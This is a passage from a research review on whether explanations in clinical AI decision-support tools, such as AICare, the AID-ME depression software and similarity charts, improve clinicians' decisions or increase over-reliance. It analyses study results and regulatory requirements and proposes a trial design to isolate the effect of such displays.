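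The interface in Zhu, Sui and colleagues' *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) included a population comparison. AICare predicts death within a year for dialysis patients and preterm birth for women carrying more than one baby. It plots a patient's risk over time, ranks the factors behind it and adds written advice. A separate view uses a sample of 100 patients to plot a chosen test result against its importance to the model and the predicted risk, and shows where the current patient falls. This view is related to a feature-distribution comparison but does not compare groups of patients.

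Sixteen clinicians each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record. With AICare, their average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, and they reported less mental effort. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, who were right in 25 of 40 assessments (62.5%) without AICare and 29 of 40 (72.5%) with it. The difference was not significant, and the study was too small to show whether the extra confidence was justified.

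Clinicians rated the population view 77 out of 100 for usefulness, slightly below the other three parts of the interface, which scored 78 to 83. Some clinicians liked seeing a patient's result in context. One obstetrician thought the view was hard to learn and better suited to engineers checking the model, and another saw its value mainly in research. The study cannot show whether the view affected decisions, because clinicians used either the whole interface or no AI.

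### Plausibility taken as correctness

One proposed reason why explanations increase over-reliance is that people who cannot check the advice judge whether the explanation sounds sensible. The results for lay participants in the skin disease experiment are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues measured how much each kind of advice changed these participants' accuracy in telling melanoma from a harmless mole, and the table shows their results. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often the AI would have to be right for the gains to equal the losses.

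| What people saw | Gain when the AI was right (points) | Loss when the AI was wrong (points) | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 8.6 | 14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | 9.5 | 15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | 10.9 | 17.0 | 61% |
| Written reasons | 13.4 | 21.1 | 61% |

Written reasons produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, while the break-even point hardly changed. They made people follow the AI more often, but not much better at judging when to follow it. Showing similar images had the same effect to a lesser degree. Because the AI was right for 10 of every 12 images, following it more often raised overall accuracy. If the AI had been right only half the time, the more persuasive explanations would have done slightly more harm.

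The radiologists' results are also partly consistent with this account. Given step-by-step reasoning, they accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan, but the errors in the reasoning did not stop them from accepting it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that people take such text as evidence of understanding, even though it may not describe how the model reached its answer. They recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons. Their argument is conceptual, and the experiments so far do not justify that recommendation.

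Implausible explanations can help clinicians reject bad advice. One chief physician distrusted AICare after its written advice flagged a digestive disease that, according to the record, the patient did not have. But an unfamiliar reason can be useful too. Another doctor said that the model's emphasis on sodium and the hormone PTH "opened up my thinking".

This mechanism probably affects similarity charts. The DPNN's distances do not depend on the treatment, so its chart would look just as convincing if the model ranked the drugs in the opposite order. A psychiatrist could use the chart to notice that someone had entered the wrong age, but not that the model had overestimated the benefit of venlafaxine.

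### Limited time

Explanations might also fail because clinicians have no time to study them. The sleep experiment partly supports this, because the specialists did best with the transparent version during a separate review and took longer to use it. In the brain scan experiment, correct advice with annotations did not significantly speed up reading compared with working without AI.

Lack of time cannot explain all the results, however. Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists unlimited time, but the radiologists still rejected wrong diagnoses no more often with step-by-step reasoning than with a diagnosis alone. Jackson and colleagues describe one study that imposed a time limit. The limit lowered accuracy among clinicians without AI, but those with AI relied on the advice and performed as well as clinicians who had no limit. This shows that AI advice can compensate for time pressure, but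 it does not show that clinicians would have used an explanation better with more time.

Lack of time is probably a greater obstacle to using feature-by-feature similarity charts than to using annotations on a scan. A radiologist can look straight at a marked area, while the DPNN's full chart would give a psychiatrist 57 scores to compare.

### Expertise

Expert clinicians have more knowledge to draw on when questioning an explanation. In Jackson and colleagues' review, two studies found that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Findings on who benefits more from AI were less consistent. Nine studies found similar benefits for experts and non-experts, six found greater benefits for non-experts, and two found greater benefits for experts. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study of explained advice in which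 the researchers suggested that non-specialists may benefit most. They have more to gain from accurate advice, but may also find it harder to recognise a mistake.

In the skin disease experiment, wrong advice barely lowered physicians' accuracy. This is weak evidence that expertise protects them, because they diagnosed only 11.5% of the images correctly without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they misdiagnosed every image that the AI got wrong. Most physicians had only two or three such images. With an 11.5% chance of being right on each, a physician who ignored the AI would still meet this definition about three-quarters of the time. This makes the comparison with medical students, more of whom were classed as deferential, hard to interpret.

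In the AICare study, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among three junior ones. The seniors also examined the risk curve more closely. Both groups were very small, and the juniors' decline amounts to two fewer correct assessments out of 15, so neither change is reliable evidence.

The antidepressant experiment is a stronger reason not to depend on expertise. Most participants were psychiatrists and half of all participants had prescribed antidepressants for at least ten years, yet wrong recommendations led to worse choices. A radiologist can compare an explanation with the scan, but a psychiatrist has no independent way to check a distance in latent space. Expertise may therefore protect clinicians less when they use similarity charts, although a psychiatrist could still reject a drug that is clearly unsuitable for the patient.

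### Agreement with the clinician's first choice

An explanation cannot change a decision if the clinician already agrees with the advice, but it may make the clinician more confident. One chief physician used AICare to check whether the data supported her own line of thought. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that AI with explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust more than conventional AI did. If clinicians mostly use explanations as confirmation, one would expect their confidence to rise without a clear rise in accuracy.

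Prior agreement does not account for the antidepressant results, because clinicians usually chose a different drug from the one the AI recommended. Explanations could therefore have changed many decisions. Yet when the recommendation was right, clinicians' average score was almost the same with a feature list (0.397) as with no explanation (0.394). Their confidence did not rise either, at 3.67 out of 5 without AI, 3.65 with right recommendations and 3.62 with wrong ones.

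The order in which clinicians see information also matters. Xu and colleagues classed a larger share of primary care physicians as deferential, by 19 percentage points, when the physicians saw the AI's written reasons before rather than after making their own diagnosis. Final accuracy did not depend on the order. Jackson and colleagues describe another study in which clinicians performed better when the AI's recommendation came first. An accurate AI can improve decisions while making clinicians less independent, so asking for the clinician's choice first is most useful when the AI is often wrong.

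The effect of a similarity chart would depend on the drug the doctor already had in mind. A doctor who planned to prescribe venlafaxine might feel reassured to see that the patient is closest to cluster C, where venlafaxine had the highest remission rate. The same chart would give a doctor who planned to prescribe sertraline no reason specific to this patient to change the plan.

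## Trials and use in patient care

No trial has tested a patient-to-cluster display on real patients. The closest trial tested Aifred Health's depression software, which used a different model from the DPNN and explained its predictions by listing the patient's own answers.

### The AID-ME trial

Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues published the trial's results in August 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*. They call the trial "cluster randomized", but the clusters are clinicians, not groups of similar patients. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to use the software or work without it, and all of a clinician's patients joined the same group. If they had randomized patients instead, a clinician could have applied lessons from the software to patients in the control group.

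The trial had 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States, with 25 in the software group and 22 in the control group. Only 27 of them recruited patients. Of 74 eligible patients with at least moderate depression, 53 entered the software group and 21 the control group. The researchers analysed the 61 who had at least one symptom rating after the start of the trial.

All patients filled in questionnaires through the same app. Control clinicians received the results as PDFs, a copy of the Canadian depression guidelines and a presentation about them. Clinicians in the software group had the same training, but their software also led them through the guidelines step by step and ranked ten treatments by predicted probability of remission. They could ignore both the guidance and the rankings. Patients and symptom raters did not know who was in which group, but the clinicians did.

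The main outcome was remission at the end of each patient's time in the study, which lasted up to 12 weeks. The researchers defined remission as a score below 11 on the MADRS, a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms.

| Outcome | Software (42 patients) | Control (19 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 12 (28.6%) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Score at least halved | 17 (40.5%) | 3 (15.8%) | 0.06 |
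| Average fall in score | 12.0 points | 4.9 points | 0.05 |
| Average fall per week | 1.26 points | 0.37 points | 0.03 |

The published counts imply a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 44 percentage points for the difference in remission rates. The interval for the 7.1-point difference in the average fall in score is about 0 to 14 points.

The remission result depends heavily on there having been no remissions in the control group. Benrimoh and colleagues expected about 10% of such patients, many of whom had recurrent depression and other psychiatric conditions, to reach remission. At that rate, about two of the 19 control patients would have reached remission, raising the p-value from 0.01 to about 0.19, and the trial's main finding would not have been statistically significant.

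Missing ratings are a smaller threat to the result. Eleven patients in the software group and two in the control group had no second rating. If none of them had recovered, the remission rates would have been 23% and 0%, still a significant difference. The statistical test also treated patients of the same clinician as independent, but with only two or three patients per recruiting clinician, correcting for this would probably change little.

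Recruitment is a greater concern, because clinicians knew their group before they invited patients, and those with the software recruited more than twice as many. They may have chosen different kinds of patients or, as the researchers acknowledge, may also have been more motivated in treating them. The trial also stopped early for lack of money. The plan required 325 patients, according to the trial's 2024 preprint, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Depression*. Aifred Health helped to fund the trial, and many of the researchers worked for the company or held its shares, so the independent replication they recommend is particularly important.

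Adverse events, including side effects, were less frequent with the software, at 1.9 per patient compared with 2.7. All three serious events occurred in the software group: an emergency visit for suicidal thoughts, a short hospital stay after a panic attack with suicidal thoughts, and an overdose of six duloxetine pills. All three patients recovered, and the investigators at their sites judged the events unrelated to the software. This is reassuring, but the safety analysis included only 48 patients from the software group. If a harm affects one patient in 20, there is about a 9% chance that none of those 48 would have experienced it.

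### The model and its explanation

*Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction* (2024) describes the model used in the trial. Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues trained and tested it on data from 9,042 adults in earlier antidepressant studies. Its inputs were the treatment and 25 facts about each patient, including age, sex, insomnia, guilt and suicidal thoughts. Unlike the DPNN, the model had no prototypes.

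Its AUC was 0.65 on 875 patients held back for testing, close to the DPNN's 0.67. Its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points across groups of patients. But at a 50% threshold, it identified only 47% of the patients who recovered.

The researchers estimated that choosing treatments with the model would raise the remission rate from 43% to about 55%. They used the same kind of calculation as for the DPNN, but ran it on the same patients they had used to train and tune the model, which tends to overstate a model's performance.

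Much of the predicted gain came from escitalopram, which had the highest remission rate in the data and which the model usually ranked first. A clinician could have followed much of the model's advice by prescribing escitalopram to everyone who could take it. The model's rankings of the other nine treatments varied more, which could help a patient who had already tried escitalopram. However, the model did not account for earlier treatment failures.

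The clinician saw three figures beside each treatment: the patient's probability of remission, the average of the patient's ten probabilities, and the 43% remission rate in the training data. The software also listed the five answers that most influenced the prediction for that treatment. It chose them with guided backpropagation, a feature attribution method that traces a prediction back through the network to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each input. In a published example, a question about digestive symptoms came first for escitalopram, while the list for duloxetine included worry about physical illness.

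One advantage of this explanation over the DPNN's distances is that its list can differ from drug to drug. The only comparison with past patients is the 43% baseline, which shows whether this patient's prospects are better or worse than average, but not which past patients were similar.

### Why the trial cannot isolate the explanation

The software group had guideline prompts, predictions and explanations, and the control group had none of them. Suppose the prompts raised the remission rate by 20 percentage points, the predictions raised it by 10 and the explanations lowered it by 5. The trial would show a 25-point benefit, but it would not show that the software would have worked better without the explanations. A larger trial of the same design would measure the total effect more precisely but still could not measure the effect of each component.

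The usage logs suggest that the guideline prompts had more opportunities to affect care:

| Visit | Clinicians who opened the guideline module | Clinicians who opened the AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Start of treatment | 69% | 67% |
| Week 2 | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4–6 | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 47% | 0% |

This pattern follows from the design, because the model was meant to help with the first choice of treatment, while the guideline module gave new advice at every visit. For example, the module reminded the clinician to consider changing the treatment if a patient had barely improved after four weeks. A good first choice can affect a patient for months, so the logs do not prove that the prompts had more effect than the model. They also do not show whether clinicians who opened the AI results read the five answers.

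Benrimoh and colleagues state in their preprint that separating the components would have required additional groups, which was not possible. The researchers could still calculate what the model would have recommended for control patients, because those patients and their clinicians also filled in its questionnaires. If clinicians with the software prescribed the model's recommended drugs more often than control clinicians did, that would suggest that the predictions had influenced prescribing, but it would not show whether the explanations had contributed.

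### An earlier study in seven physicians' practices

Before the trial, Aifred Health tested an earlier version of the software in Quebec. *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Popescu, Golden and colleagues, 2021) covers seven physicians and the 14 patients who completed the study. Each patient had one appointment without the software, then at least two with it.

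The physicians opened the module containing the guidelines and predictions at 13 of 14 first appointments with the software and 13 of 14 second appointments. This use was high, but study staff had trained the physicians and were available to help, and the physicians may have opened the module without reading the AI results.

Appointments averaged 19.5 minutes without the software, then 17.7 and 21.5 minutes at the first and second appointments with it. Popescu and colleagues conclude that the software did not significantly lengthen appointments. But the published figures imply a margin of error of about six minutes for the difference between two visits, so the second appointment with the software could have averaged up to eight minutes longer than the one without. The researchers had considered a five-minute increase clinically important.

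In interviews for *A mixed-methods feasibility study* (Qassim, Golden and colleagues, 2023), five of the seven physicians said they used the software to confirm their decisions. Three said they did not understand how the AI worked. One psychiatrist paid less attention to the predictions when the drugs had similar probabilities, much like a physician in the simulated consultations.

The physicians trusted the software partly because its recommendations matched their own judgment, and one was "never surprised" by them. But four said the software had made them more open to drugs they might not otherwise have considered. The study cannot show how often they acted on this, because many patients were already taking medication when the physician first used the software, and there was no control group.

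### Similar patients on request at Stanford

Stanford has used information about similar patients in real care without building it into a recommendation model. In *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) proposed a consultation service for cases where guidelines give no clear answer. A doctor would send a question to a team of medical and data experts, who would search health records and report what happened to similar patients.

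*Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs in healthcare* (2023) describes how the service's staff first turned each question into a precise comparison. For example, a doctor might ask whether adults with kidney disease who started one drug went into hospital less often within a year than those who started another. The team then analysed de-identified records, using statistical methods designed to make treatment comparisons fairer, and wrote a report with a researcher's interpretation.

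Clinicians submitted 154 questions between February 2017 and August 2019, about five a month. This shows some demand, but the number is small for a large medical centre. The service was intended for unusual problems. Robert Harrington, a Stanford professor of medicine, said in Stanford Medicine's *Data dealers* that it was not for cases where doctors already knew what to do, and that it "doesn't tell physicians what to do".

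Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2021) described the service in *Using Aggregate Patient Data at the Bedside via an On-Demand Consultation Service*. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Launching eConsult Service for Community Physicians*, the project led to a company, Atropos Health, which now sells this kind of evidence. However, no controlled study appears to have measured whether doctors who received a report made different or better decisions than those who did not.

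The Stanford reports avoided some of the problems with the DPNN's charts. The doctor's question determined which patients counted as similar, so the doctor could see the criteria. An expert could also warn that patients on one drug had been sicker from the start, which a table of remission rates by cluster would not show. But expert analysis takes time. A psychiatrist choosing a first antidepressant in a 20-minute appointment could not wait for a report, though one treating a patient after several treatments had failed might be able to.

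### What regulators require

Developers who want the US exemption from medical device regulation must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation. Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, they can help to meet this condition by describing in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and its clinical validation results. The software should also show clinicians relevant facts about the patient and any important gaps in the data.

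A chart of distances alone would probably not pass this test, because it does not explain why one drug ranked above another. It could be part of an adequate explanation if the software also showed how many patients in each cluster took each drug, how many recovered and which trials the patients came from. Even then, a doctor would find it hard to check the final step from distances to probabilities.

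The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body. Software that recommends treatments generally needs this assessment. Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. The design must also let the people overseeing the system recognise the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

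These duties do not yet bind developers of medical devices. The Act's original text applied them to such devices from August 2, 2027, and amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 set August 2, 2028 as the latest date.

The Act does not prescribe a particular kind of explanation, so a similarity chart could help meet its requirements. A chart that shows a 90-year-old as a perfect match for patients whose average age is 50 would make the output harder to interpret correctly, but a chart that shows the actual distance between them and includes a warning that the model was trained on few similar patients would help the doctor recognise the model's limits. Neither the US test nor these EU duties specifically require a developer to show that explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

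### A trial that would isolate the display

To measure the effect of a similarity chart, researchers would have to give every clinician the same model, recommendations and guidelines, and randomise only the display. One group would see the ranked drugs and their probabilities, and another would also see the DPNN's charts. A third could see the ranked drugs with a chart calculated for a different patient. If clinicians were equally likely to accept the advice with real and mismatched charts, they would be responding to the presence of a chart rather than its content.

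The first stage should use written cases, so that researchers can include wrong advice without harming anyone. An expert panel would choose cases in which some drugs were clearly suitable and others clearly unsuitable. Clinicians would choose a drug, see the recommendation and display, and choose again. For each case, some clinicians would receive right advice and others wrong advice, as in the ChestAId experiment.

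The wrong advice should include errors that the chart could reveal and errors that it could not:

| Recommendation | Could the chart help? | Result if the chart improves judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Right | It might reassure the clinician | Clinicians accept it at least as often |
| Wrong because someone entered the wrong age | Yes, the patient would look close to the wrong age group | Clinicians accept it less often |
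| Wrong because the model overestimates a drug's benefit | No, the distances do not depend on the drug | Clinicians do not accept it more often |

The last row is the most important test for over-reliance. If clinicians accepted more of these recommendations when they saw the chart, they would be treating evidence of similarity as evidence that the drug works.

Such an experiment is feasible. Suppose clinicians accept half of the wrong recommendations without a chart, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. They would need about 385 responses to wrong advice in each group. If each clinician saw four wrong recommendations, and answers from the same clinician had a correlation of 0.1, they would need about 125 clinicians per group, or 375 for three groups. The earlier antidepressant experiment had 220.

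The second stage would take place in clinics, with clinicians randomised to see the chart or not. Researchers could not deliberately give real patients bad advice, and the AID-ME team considered it ethically questionable even to give control clinicians fake predictions. The software would instead record each clinician's first choice, whether they opened the chart, their final choice and the time they took. Raters who did not know the group assignments would assess remission after 12 weeks, and the researchers would also record side effects and treatment changes.

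Remission alone would be an impractical main outcome, because a chart can improve recovery only by changing the treatment. The AID-ME model predicted that a patient's chance of remission would differ by an average of 10.8 percentage points between the best and worst drugs. If the chart moved one patient in ten from the worst drug to the best, remission would rise by only about 1.1 points. Detecting a rise from 30% to 31.1% would take about 28,000 patients per group, even before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. The clinic stage should therefore focus on changes in prescribing and use remission and side effects mainly to check for harm. Evidence on whether those changes were likely to be good would have to come from the written cases.
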